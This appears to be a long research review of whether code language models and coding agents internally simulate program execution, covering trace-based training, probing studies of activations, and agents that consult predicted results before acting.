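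So even accurate information about execution gave these models little help, perhaps partly because traces are long and repetitive. On two of the three collections, failed fixes tended to have longer traces, although harder bugs may also produce longer ones. Shortened traces written by GPT-4 gave more consistent results than the raw traces.

Haque and colleagues also had the models trace the faulty program themselves. This usually produced fewer working fixes than giving them the failing test alone, perhaps because the traces were unreliable. In a separate check, GPT-4 reproduced the whole trace exactly for only 10 of 38 failing programs. But on one collection, GPT-4's fixes worked 60.2% of the time when it traced the program itself, better than with the real trace. The models in this study are several generations old, and newer ones may make better use of both kinds of trace.

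### Gains when a model checks its own solutions

The best evidence that simulation can improve coding comes from *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at Meta and other institutions. Its first result matches Meta's earlier experiment. Adding plain-language traces to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its CRUXEval-O score from 48.5% to 75.5% but left its LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged, at 41.3% compared with 41.4% before.

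The researchers then trained models to use their own predictions. They took a version of CWM without its final tuning and used reinforcement learning to teach it to predict outputs and solve programming contest problems. Contest problems come with a few sample inputs and their expected outputs. The model writes a solution, predicts what the code would print for each sample input, and compares that with the expected output. It then submits the solution or rewrites it, writing up to ten versions in total.

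In one problem, a program must determine whether typing a given string, with Backspace in place of some of the keys, can produce another string. CWM's first program didn't account for pressing Backspace before anything had been typed. CWM worked through the program on a sample test and predicted that it would output "NO" for all four cases, although two should have been "YES". The mismatch led CWM to the missing case, and it corrected the program.

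The table shows the share of contest problems solved in each of two sets. The model in the first row was trained to solve problems with similar reinforcement learning, but not to predict outputs.

| Model based on CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench subset |
|---|---|---|
| Solves problems in one attempt | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Checks solutions with predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Checks solutions by running them | 65.3% | 63.8% |

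Predicted outputs gave about half the benefit of running the code. The gains are roughly seven problems out of 282 and four out of 287, so their exact size is uncertain. But extra attempts alone don't explain them. When the released version of CWM used the same procedure without the new training, its scores fell by 4.8 and 7.4 points. Qwen3-32B's scores fell by 10.6 and 20.1 points. Both models often predicted outputs incorrectly and failed to use the feedback.

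The improvement also came entirely from checking solutions after writing them. On CodeContests, the model that learned to predict outputs solved 57.8% of the problems with its first solution, 3 points below the model that only learned to solve them. Later revisions fixed 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%, raising the share of problems solved to 63.2%. If better simulation had guided the model as it wrote, the first solutions should have improved too. They may have been worse because the model spent part of its training on prediction.

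In a simpler method, the model wrote several solutions and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most sample tests. This beat a single attempt by 2 to 8 points, and it helped both CWM and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In this study, a model's predictions affect which program it submits, which is closer to the use claim than anything in Meta's 8-billion-parameter experiment. However, the predictions are written text, and the surrounding procedure determines when the model makes them, so the results don't show that an internal program state guides its choices. The study also covers only single-file contest problems and leaves whole repositories to future work.

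### Why so little carries over

Traces may teach a narrow skill, which would fit the flat scores on HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified. The skill is a little broader than the training task, though, since training on Meta's traces also improved input prediction. But in the study by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, training on outputs slightly worsened input prediction.

Another reading is that agents gain little from learning to simulate code because they can run it. In one of Meta's examples, CWM worked out what its C++ program should return for several strings, then compiled and ran the program to check. An agent that can run its code needs simulation mainly to save time. It may also be able to recover from wrong predictions. In *SWE-World* (2026), a language model replaces the agent's computer and predicts what each command would return. Having that model reason before predicting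 raised the agent's success rate only from 55.2% to 56.0%.

Access to a computer can't be the only reason traces didn't help agents, because traces also didn't help models that write solutions to HumanEval or LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt, and those models can't run anything.

The benefit might also appear only in larger models or after reinforcement learning. Meta expects that a model that already knows how its environment responds will learn more quickly which actions earn rewards, but its 8-billion-parameter experiment ended too early to test this. The contest results partly support the idea, since the gains came after reinforcement learning. But a 7-billion-parameter model also improved, so a larger model doesn't seem necessary, and the training also made the models much better at predicting their own programs' outputs.

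The explanation that best fits all these results is that models learn to simulate code but rarely use the skill unless their training or the surrounding procedure makes them. Meta compares them to language models before chain-of-thought prompting, which had abilities that nobody yet knew how to draw out. In research on simulators written as programs, *Agent2World* (2025) similarly found that accurately predicting the next state was not enough for effective planning.

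A more decisive experiment would train two large models that differ only in whether they saw traces, give both the same reinforcement learning, and test them on real repositories with and without permission to run code. If agents use simulation to choose their edits, the trace-trained model should lead by more when neither model can run code.

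## What probes find inside models that read, run and edit code

When a model answers f(1, 3) = 6 directly, researchers have no written trace like CWM's to examine, so they train probes to look for the program state in its activations. The evidence that this state is present is strongest for small models and very short programs, and much weaker for real code. In coding agents, a probe can often predict whether the current code passes its tests, but it may do so without using any information about the program.

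### How probing works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks y as it reads f. The researcher gives the model thousands of similar programs and records its activations at one layer and one position in the text, often the last token. Each recording is a list of numbers, h, which may be a few thousand long. An interpreter runs the same programs and supplies the true value of y as a label. Without changing the language model, the researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations and tests the classifier on new programs.

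For a yes-or-no property, such as whether y is even, the classifier is usually a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the property holds, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b. A linear probe like this only adds up weighted activations, so it has little ability to work through a program on its own.

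Many studies evaluate probes by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the property holds than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high probe score doesn't prove that the model worked out the value. A more powerful probe might do the computation itself. The value might also appear in the prompt, as 1 and 3 do in f(1, 3), so the activations may contain only a copy of it. Or the probe might pick up something that tends to accompany the property being tested, such as the difficulty of the task.

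A common control is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, point out that on some tasks probes have learned random labels about as well as real ones, which suggests that they could have learned the real task without the model's help. But shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, including links through the prompt or the task's difficulty, so a score that falls to chance doesn't show which link the original probe used. A stricter baseline can be more informative. For example, if the prompt shows three possible values, the probe should do better than a guess among those three.

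Only an intervention on the activations can test whether the model uses what the probe finds, so these controls cannot show that it does. Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change in any direction can alter the model's answer.

### A small model trained on robot programs

Research on program state inside language models began with a toy problem. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter Transformer on programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Each program had 6 to 10 commands, without loops or branches, which could make the robot move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its final one. The examples did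 not include the intermediate grids.

After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples. Jin and Rinard used probes on its activations after each command it wrote to predict the robot's position relative to its start, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. During the second half of training, the geometric mean of the three probe accuracies rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

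To find out how much of the score came from the probes themselves, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the commands and recalculated the robot's path. They then trained new probes to predict the new path from the model's original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have interpreted that list just as well.

| Probe for the current state | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
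|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| 1-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 2-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the probes did worse under the new rules, which is evidence that the activations hold more than a list of commands. But the 2-layer probe still scored 76.1% under these rules, which the model had never learned, so the probe's own computation could account for much of its original score.

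The reassigned rules may also be harder to predict, because four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two under the real rules. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and it lowered the scores by only about 2 to 6 points. One would expect a small drop even if the model represents the robot's state, because the new path is mostly a mirror image of the real one. In their later paper, Jin and Rinard work out when such a comparison is valid. One condition is that the new rules must be at least as easy to probe in a model trained on them as the real rules are in the original model.

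Jin and Rinard also probed for states that the robot had not yet reached. Two commands ahead, the 2-layer probe scored 77.3%, slightly above the 75.6% from repeating the robot's true current state. One command ahead, repeating the current state did better, with 83.9% against 79.2%. This baseline is hard to beat because it is given the true current state, which the probe isn't. If the probe had only read the current state with 82.3% accuracy and repeated it, we would expect a score of roughly 0.823 × 0.756, or 62%, two commands ahead.

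So the activations probably contain some information about commands the model hasn't written yet. However, the prompt shows the final grids, so near the end of a program the robot's future position is already visible. This could also explain part of the drop under the new rules, since the final grids fit only the real rules.

### What probes read in coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) applied probes to agents working on real software. They ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers more programming languages. Up to ten attempts per task produced 22,714 runs, with a median length of 52 steps. A step is one response from the model and the result of the command it issued.

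Silva and colleagues recorded activations at every fifth token the models wrote, 22.4 million recordings in total. They also saved the code after each edit and checked it for four properties. For each property, they trained logistic regression probes at five layers. They kept all runs of a task in the same split, so no test task appeared in the training data. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

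| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test suite | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50. When Silva and colleagues trained a probe on one benchmark and tested it on the other, its scores for predicting whether code would pass the test suite fell by less than 0.1 at the middle layers, which generally gave the best results.

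These results show that the activations carry information related to whether the code works, but not that the agent represents the program's state, such as a variable's value or the current position in the code. Whether the code passes a test suite isn't part of that state. An agent also sees the results of any tests it runs, so a probe might only be detecting that the last test failed.

Another problem is that the labels for the first three properties in the table are always "no" before the agent's first edit. Until then the code is unchanged, so it still fails the tests for the issue, it fails as many tests as it did at the start, and the agent hasn't broken anything. A probe can therefore score well just by detecting whether the agent has started editing.

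For example, suppose that 40% of the recordings come before the first edit, and half of the rest have the label "yes". A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would have an AUC of 0.79. The real proportions may differ, but this score is within the range that Silva and colleagues found.

The probe for the fourth property, whether Laguna's code parses or compiles, may simply have been detecting the programming language, since code in some languages failed to compile more often. On SWE-Bench Pro, the probe already reached 0.76 at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text. It did little better than chance when applied to the other benchmark.

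### Whether the agents look ahead

Silva and colleagues also claim that the activations reveal the results of edits the agent hasn't made yet. They call this a "latent programming horizon". To measure it, they trained probes to predict the label that would apply k steps later, with k from 0 to 50. They left out the last 50 steps of each run so that every value of k used the same recordings.

The curves in the main text are for Laguna. The AUC for predicting whether the code passes its tests started at about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench Pro. It dropped to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 by 50 steps. Silva and colleagues describe the horizon as roughly 25 steps.

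However, the code's label doesn't change between edits, and edits are rare. The median run has two, and 38% of runs have at most one. The label 25 steps ahead will often match the current one, so a probe that could read only the current label would still do well. Jin and Rinard compared their probes with a baseline that repeated the current state, but Silva and colleagues did not.

Knowing how far along the agent is would also help. An agent that is still reading files probably won't have a working fix in five steps, whereas one that has just edited the right function might. As k increases, more of the agents will have made an edit by then, so this clue becomes less useful. That matches the steep early fall in the curves. It also fits the higher AUCs at k = 0 when the last 50 steps of each run were left out, which were 0.77 and 0.82, compared with 0.73 when whole runs were included. Leaving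 out those steps keeps mostly the early part of a run, when the agent is less likely to have edited anything.

Task difficulty could explain the weak signal that remains at 50 steps. If a model's activations reflect how easy a task is, a probe can predict success at any distance without information about a particular edit.

The study's controls don't rule out these explanations. Shuffling the labels removes all the clues at once, and an easy task or an agent that has started editing would look similar on both benchmarks. In an appendix, Silva and colleagues repeat the analysis up to 15 steps ahead with shorter runs included. The curves have the same shape, so excluding those runs didn't create the pattern.

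A better test would use only cases where the agent makes an edit between the recording and the predicted label. It would compare runs of the same task at the same stage with the same current label. If a probe could still predict which run was about to succeed, neither task difficulty nor unchanged labels could explain its accuracy.

### Recognising the problem instead of the program

Other studies make the difficulty explanation more plausible. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 LiveCodeBench problems and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt. A linear probe on these activations predicted, with an AUC of 0.88, whether the model's first attempt would pass. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and removing its linear effect from the activations lowered the probe's AUC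 only to 0.84. The model had not yet written any code, so the probe must have used information about the problem or about how the model was going to approach it.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) more directly separated detecting faulty programs from recognizing hard problems. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten solutions to each problem, then label each one correct or incorrect. They calculated the usual AUC across all solutions and a second AUC that compares only right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so that knowing how hard a problem is can't help.

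| Where the probe reads the activations | Qwen3-Coder, all solutions | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all solutions | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| End of the finished code | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that had seen only the problem did almost as well as one that had seen the code. Seeing the finished code helped somewhat when the probe had to compare solutions to the same problem, but the probe's AUC was only 0.62. The evidence that activations can reveal whether a particular program is correct is stronger for gpt-oss, with an AUC of 0.78. But when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on solutions in one programming language and tested it on another, the AUC fell to 0.62.

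Campos and colleagues also took probes trained on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and tested them on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The probes still predicted to some extent which programs would pass, but they couldn't predict whether the model's own verdict on a program was right. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUC for predicting whether the verdict was right fell from 0.70 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. The transfer between benchmarks that Silva and colleagues reported could therefore come from a probe that mainly detects difficult tasks.

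In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of programs that differed only in a fault, which they introduced with a small edit such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. This training should help if probes detect faults. On BigCodeBench, the probe separated the pairs accurately, but the training didn't make it any better at picking the correct program from several that a model had written. The best way to extract the signal also varied by model and benchmark.

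### Values that a program computes

Program state consists of values such as y = 2, which are harder to find in activations than general signs of success. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) looked for these values in cases where a model gave the wrong answer. Most of their paper concerns values written in the prompt, as in Karim and colleagues' recall experiment, but they also tested values that a program has to compute.

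Ravulapalli and Chadha ran reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP and recorded the final values of variables. Four code models predicted these values correctly 70% to 75% of the time. The researchers then tested how well a probe could identify the right value. On three of the models, the probe passed the 20% threshold they had set in advance, which was twice the accuracy expected from guessing at random among ten possible values.

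But many of the correct values also appeared in the prompt. A random guess among the values in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and the probes were right only 0.9 to 1.2 times as often. For all four models, the difference from guessing was within the margin of error, so the probes may have found little more than a copy of the text.

An intervention by Ravulapalli and Chadha was also inconclusive. They shifted the activations toward the value found by the probe and, as a control, toward a wrong value. The wrong value made the model less accurate in all 18 runs with artificial prompts, but with real code it corrected some errors in every model. In the model with the clearest results, the probe's value corrected 49% of errors and the wrong value corrected 33%. Much of the benefit must therefore come from disturbing the activations rather than from the value itself.

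They also tried CRUXEval-O, but had only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model when they had planned for at least 40, so this test is too small to count against the representation claim. Just before the model answered, however, the probe could identify the program's input, which was in the prompt, much more easily than the output, which the model had to work out.

In a more favourable test, six models followed a variable through Python programs in which the right value didn't appear in the prompt. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the baseline. This is evidence of some internal tracking, but the model's output also contained the information. The right value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe was never more accurate than a prediction from the model's output scores.

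A probe can find the right answer when the model picks the wrong one, even if the model's output scores already reveal the right answer. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1. A model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always picks 0 because that answer has the higher score. A probe could be right every time the model is wrong, but so could anyone who looked at the score for answer 1.

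### From readable answers to usable ones

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the stage between when a probe can read an answer and when the model can use it. The study tested 16 open models on 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers. One program starts with `a = 3` and `b = 4`, runs `a, b = b, a + 1` four times, and returns `a`, which is then 5. Each prompt stopped just before the answer, so the models could not write out steps first.

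Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the answer from the activations. They also copied the activations at the end of the prompt into a second prompt with the program removed, then ran the model's remaining layers. If these layers produced the right digit, the activations already held the answer in a form the model could use.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe first found the answer an average of 10.7 layers before both tests succeeded. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing". Across all 16 models, it spanned 24% to 42% of the layers.

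Chen and colleagues' way of measuring this interval tends to lengthen it. The interval starts at the first layer where the probe is right, which may be a lucky guess. A probe that made a new random guess among ten digits at each layer would have a 65% chance of being right at least once in the first ten layers. The interval also can't be negative, because it ends only when both tests succeed at the same layer, even though in about a quarter of cases the model's own layers could produce the answer before the probe could find it. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held when the tests had to succeed for two or three layers in a row, so luck is less likely to explain the whole interval.

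Chen and colleagues' interventions suggest that these activations affect the answer. In some programs, both tests succeeded at an earlier layer but the model still gave the wrong digit. When they put the earlier activations back at a later layer, the model gave the right answer in 47.8% of these cases. But they needed the correct answer to choose which activations to reuse, so a model couldn't correct itself this way.

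Chen and colleagues ran a more specific test on pairs of matching programs, one written with a loop and the other with the same commands written out in full. The 7-billion-parameter model did better on the loop versions. The researchers took the output of one component in two late layers while the model processed the loop, and inserted it while the model processed the written-out version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while output from an unrelated program corrected none.

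These results show that a model can compute an answer in its activations and that specific activations help produce that answer, but not that the model tracked a and b through each pass. The matching programs have the same answer, so the transplanted activations might carry only the final 5.

The models also did worse on longer programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached the right answer and kept it for 42.6% of programs with two arithmetic steps, but only 12.6% of those with four. Computation that it did not write out was unreliable after only a few steps, though newer and larger models may do better.

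### Information that is present and information that is used

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Linear probes could tell passing attempts from failing ones. But shifting the activations in the direction a probe associated with correct code did not reliably improve the code, and shifting them the other way made it worse. This harm isn't good evidence that the models use the direction, because disturbing the activations can damage code for many reasons.

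Campos and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which activations controlled a model's answer but didn't reliably show whether it was correct. They looked for a small part of the activations that, when copied from one case to another, carried over the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program. In some layers of gpt-oss, this worked more than 90% of the time. But a probe trained on the same part and tested on a new programming language could barely predict whether the verdict was right, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58.

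The claim that models represent program state has some support, but mostly in narrow settings. The small recurrent network trained by Siems and colleagues is the clearest case, because it lost track of the values when they disabled one mechanism. The robot experiment found signs of program state in a Transformer, but did not test whether the model used that state. Chen and colleagues intervened in ordinary code models, but on final answers rather than intermediate values. For real code, Ravulapalli and Chadha could not separate computed values from values in the prompt.

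The evidence from coding agents is weaker still. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether an agent uses the information when it acts, and they leave interventions to later work. Their results are consistent with an agent that represents its program in detail, but also with one that represents only the task's difficulty and its own progress.

A more direct test could use the factorial function. After the second pass, y is 2 in f(1, 3) and 4 in f(2, 3). Researchers could try to find where a model encodes y and replace the 2 with a 4 while the model works on f(1, 3). If the model is updating y on each pass, it should then answer 12 instead of 6. It would not get 12 from the prompt for f(1, 3) or by copying a final answer of 6.

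## Agents that consult predictions before they act

Researchers can change a model's activations to test whether an agent chooses actions by predicting their results. They can also look for predictions in sources that are easier to read, such as the agent's written reasoning or the output of a simulator it consults.

The coding agent described earlier has two possible repairs for f and a test that expects f(1, 3) to return 4. While reasoning about the bug, it might work out for itself that one repair returns 4 and the other returns 2. It might instead send both repairs to a separate predictor, such as a second language model that simulates code. Or it might run the repaired code in a scratch copy of the project, or run an executable world model, which is a program that simulates an environment.

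The agent could end up with the right repair in all three cases, but only predictions it makes itself, without being told to, are direct evidence about whether it plans internally. If another model or a running program supplies the results, the agent only has to read them and pick the better one.

### Predictions in an agent's own reasoning

The *CWM* report includes a transcript in which CWM makes its own predictions. The task is a programming contest problem about "evenly separated" strings, in which any two identical characters have an even number of characters between them. The string "abba" qualifies because it has two characters between the a's and none between the b's, but "aabba" doesn't, because it has three characters between its first and last a.

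CWM wrote a C++ program that rejects any string in which a character appears three times. This check is correct because identical characters must have an even number of characters between them, so their positions must differ by an odd number. If the first and second occurrences are an odd distance apart, and so are the second and third, then the first and third are an even distance apart, which isn't allowed.

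Before running the program, CWM wrote down what it should print for each of five test strings. For "aabba", it reasoned that the program would reach the third a at the end of the string and answer NO. It then compiled and ran the program, concluded that the results matched its predictions, and submitted the solution. Meta did not directly train CWM to check its programs this way.

The transcript is a single example that Meta chose as an illustration and shortened, so it can't show how often CWM behaves this way. The predictions also didn't change what CWM did, since it expected the program to work, ran it anyway and kept it. A case where CWM predicted a failure and rewrote the program before running it would be better evidence of planning. CWM may not have needed to trace the code to predict its output. Its reasoning mentions that the problem gives "aabba" as a string that fails, so CWM could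 have assumed the program was correct and predicted that answer.

### Studies of many transcripts

Most large studies of coding agents' detailed logs examine what the agents do, not what they expect to happen. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 runs by 125 agent configurations and classifies every tool call, but leaves out the agents' reasoning. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) covers 29,260 runs by one developer's agents. It examines the commands and small programs that agents run to find something out, which give them real rather than imagined feedback.

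*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Bouzenia and Pradel found that three agents' actions did not match their stated thoughts in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, and that these mismatches were strongly associated with failure. But an agent whose action matches its stated thought can still be wrong about the action's result.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, comes closest to a systematic study of agents' predictions. The team used reinforcement learning to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to predict what an environment returns after an action, such as the output of a shell command. They then ran the model as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and identified the steps where its reasoning contained an explicit prediction. The training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the share of completed tasks from about 33% to 40%. The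 original model also made explicit predictions, so an agent can do this without being specially trained to predict.

In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server, but the server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. The original model predicted that new routing settings would fix this, and it tried one routing change after another until it ran out of time. The trained model predicted that the server would reject the address before applying the routing settings, so it added the address to the server's table of known recipients, and the task succeeded. Unlike CWM in the contest problem, the trained model predicted that one action would fail and chose another.

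The accuracy figures don't establish the Qwen Team's conclusion that the agent improved because it got better at predicting before it acts, though that conclusion may be right. The figures cover only steps with an explicit prediction, and some predictions are easy, such as that a command to create a folder will succeed. The two versions of the model also took different steps, so they had different things to predict. The training could also have taught the model facts about mail servers that improved its predictions and its actions separately.

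Editing an agent's reasoning would be a stronger test. Suppose the agent has written that f will return 4 after one repair and 2 after the other. Researchers could swap the two numbers and let the agent continue. If it chooses by predicted results, it should now pick the repair it would otherwise have rejected. That change would show that the written predictions affect its choice, but not that the agent tracks program state in its activations.

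### A simulator that agents can ignore

An agent with access to good predictions may not use them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that handle both images and text. One of the tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so looking ahead should help.

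At each step, the agent could make a move or first try it in a simulator. In Sokoban and the three other tasks that involved acting, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Even so, most models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, the only exception being the GPT-5 family. Some models used the simulator less than 1% of the time, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones.

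Qian and colleagues attribute these results to agents' trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the simulator's output, and acting on it. They did not test coding agents, and newer models may do better. But their experiment shows that an agent can have an accurate simulator and still not use it to choose its actions. It rules out inaccurate prediction as an explanation, which the training studies with execution traces could not do.

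### Predicting what a change will break

Predictions help a coding agent most when it wouldn't otherwise see the result in time. Agents usually work in one repository and check their edits with that repository's tests. If an agent renames a field that another team's service reads, those tests can all pass while the other service fails. Testing every connected service after every edit would reveal the problem, but may take too long.

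Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained language models to predict which components a change will break. They generated artificial software systems of four to seven services each and made changes that passed the edited repository's own tests. They then ran the other components to see which failed, and fine-tuned the models on the results. The models in their main experiments had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

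The main alternative was a dependency graph, a map of which components use which others. The simplest way to use it is to mark every component that has a path to the changed part. This marks some components that can tolerate the change and misses any whose connection isn't in the graph, which was the case for 34.8% of the broken components in these systems.

On 90 changes to systems outside the training data, the language model had an F1 score of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for the graph. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed breakages:

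F1 = 2 × (breakages correctly predicted) / (breakages predicted + breakages that happened)

For example, if a change breaks three components and a model names four, two of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.571. Even the better predictor therefore makes many mistakes. It did better than the graph on failures through connections missing from the graph (F1 of 0.304 compared with 0.189), but worse on failures through connections the graph records.

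A logistic regression using only the type of change and the types of connection scored higher overall than the language models in the same comparison. Good scores on this task therefore don't require simulating in detail how the software runs.

### When to check a prediction

A prediction helps an agent only if it leads to a better decision. Su and colleagues consider an agent that is about to make a change and has estimated the probability β that the change will break a component. The agent can leave the component alone, migrate it (update it in advance to work with the change), or spend resources on a check that reveals whether it would break.

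Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for migrating a component, 5 for a breakage and 0.5 for a check. If the agent checks, it migrates the component only when the check shows that the component would otherwise break.

| Choice | Expected cost | Expected cost if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the component alone | 5β | 1.5 |
| Migrate it without checking | 1 | 1 |
| Check, then migrate if necessary | 0.5 + β | 0.8 |

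At β = 0.3, checking has the lowest expected loss. It is the best choice whenever 0.5 + β is less than both 1 and 5β, which is when β is between 0.125 and 0.5. The agent should leave the component alone if β is below that range and migrate straight away if β is above it.

The dependency graph gives only a yes or a no, equivalent to a β of 1 or 0, so an agent that trusts those answers never has a reason to check. Su and colleagues instead sample up to 64 predictions from the language model for each change and count how many include each component. If a component appears in 19 of 64 predictions, its β is about 0.3. The rule looks only one step ahead and treats the components' failures as independent, although a single cause could break several at once.

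The rule was tested on 40 tasks. An agent's score starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each broken component and 0.05 for each migration, the same 5-to-1 ratio as in the example. It also loses 0.05 for making the change. The average score was 0.757 with the language model's probabilities and 0.685 with the dependency graph.

But an agent that checked every component did better still. Its score after penalties was 0.826 when each check carried a penalty of 0.01, and 0.780 when the penalty was 0.02. On the scale of the example, those penalties are 0.2 and 0.4. Prediction is therefore most useful when real checks take a lot of time or compute, and many coding agents can run their tests with little of either.

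### Letting the trained model act

In the main experiment in *Software World Models*, the trained model itself listed the components that a change might affect, then chose which to migrate, without a separate predictor or a decision rule. It left an average of 0.36 components broken per task, down from 0.60 before training, and its score rose from 0.721 to 0.773.

The score rose more on real software libraries, from 0.453 to 0.613, although the number of broken components per task fell only from 0.387 to 0.309. If the same scoring formula applied, with a penalty of 0.25 for each broken component, that drop accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.16 gain. Most of the gain must then have come from making fewer migrations. The trained model was evidently better at identifying which components it could safely leave alone.

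This is closer to an agent using its own predictions, because one model both predicts and chooses. The model still produced the list because the task required it to. Su and colleagues also point out that they would need to compare their model with one given ordinary fine-tuning to tell whether learning about consequences caused the improvement. Any practice with the task format might have helped.

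### Why the kind of error matters

Two equally large errors in β can raise the expected loss by very different amounts. Suppose a component's true probability of breaking is 0.3, so the best choice is to check it, with an expected loss of 0.8. If the predictor gives 0.05, the agent leaves the component alone, and the expected loss rises by 0.7 to 1.5. If the predictor gives 0.55, the agent migrates the component, and the expected loss rises by only 0.2 to 1, although both estimates are off by 0.25. An estimate of 0.45 would not raise the expected loss, because the agent would still check.

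Su and colleagues found a similar effect. They added random errors to perfect predictions until the F1 score matched the language model's. Compared with these altered predictions, the language model's predictions led to better decisions about which components to migrate, but worse decisions about which of several changes to make.

To choose between changes, the agent compares how many components each would break, but to plan migrations it needs to know which ones. If a predictor names two components and two others break instead, its count is still correct for choosing between changes, but its list is useless for planning migrations. Across the predictors tested, accuracy at comparing two changes was a much better guide than F1 to how well an agent would choose between changes. Its correlation with the resulting losses was −0.93, compared with −0.56 for F1.

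The same caution applies to benchmarks of program execution. CRUXEval-O counts every wrong output prediction equally, but an agent choosing between two repairs only needs to know which one passes the test. If the correct output is 4 and the agent predicts 4 for the correct repair and 3 for the other, it picks the right one even if the other actually returns 2.

### Predicted results in place of real ones

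In *SWE-World*, the agent reads and edits real files, but a language model predicts what programs would output, so the agent never gets a real test result. An agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with real execution and 60.2% with the best predictor.

The predictor had an advantage that may have kept the loss down to 8 points. Its prompt included the true fix for each issue, which the agent couldn't see and which isn't available in ordinary use. The predictor could therefore compare the agent's edits with the fix instead of working out what the code would do, and its output could pass hints about the fix to the agent.

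Another of the paper's results has the same problem. A second predictor estimated whether each of eight attempts would pass the hidden tests, and choosing the attempt with the best estimate raised a different agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. The predictions did determine which attempt was chosen, but the second predictor also had the true fix in its prompt, along with the hidden tests.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem and studied an agent whose programs train machine-learning models and can therefore take a long time to run. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what such a program would print, including error messages and its final score on validation data. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models that had no such training.

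At each step, the agent uses the predicted outputs of four candidate programs to pick or build one. It then runs that program if the predictor's confidence is low or the predicted score would be a new best. The confidence thresholds account for the resources a run would use, much like the rule for checking components. A faulty program usually crashes within seconds, so the agent can quickly see the actual error by running it. A program that works may train for hours, so the agent accepts the prediction at lower confidence.

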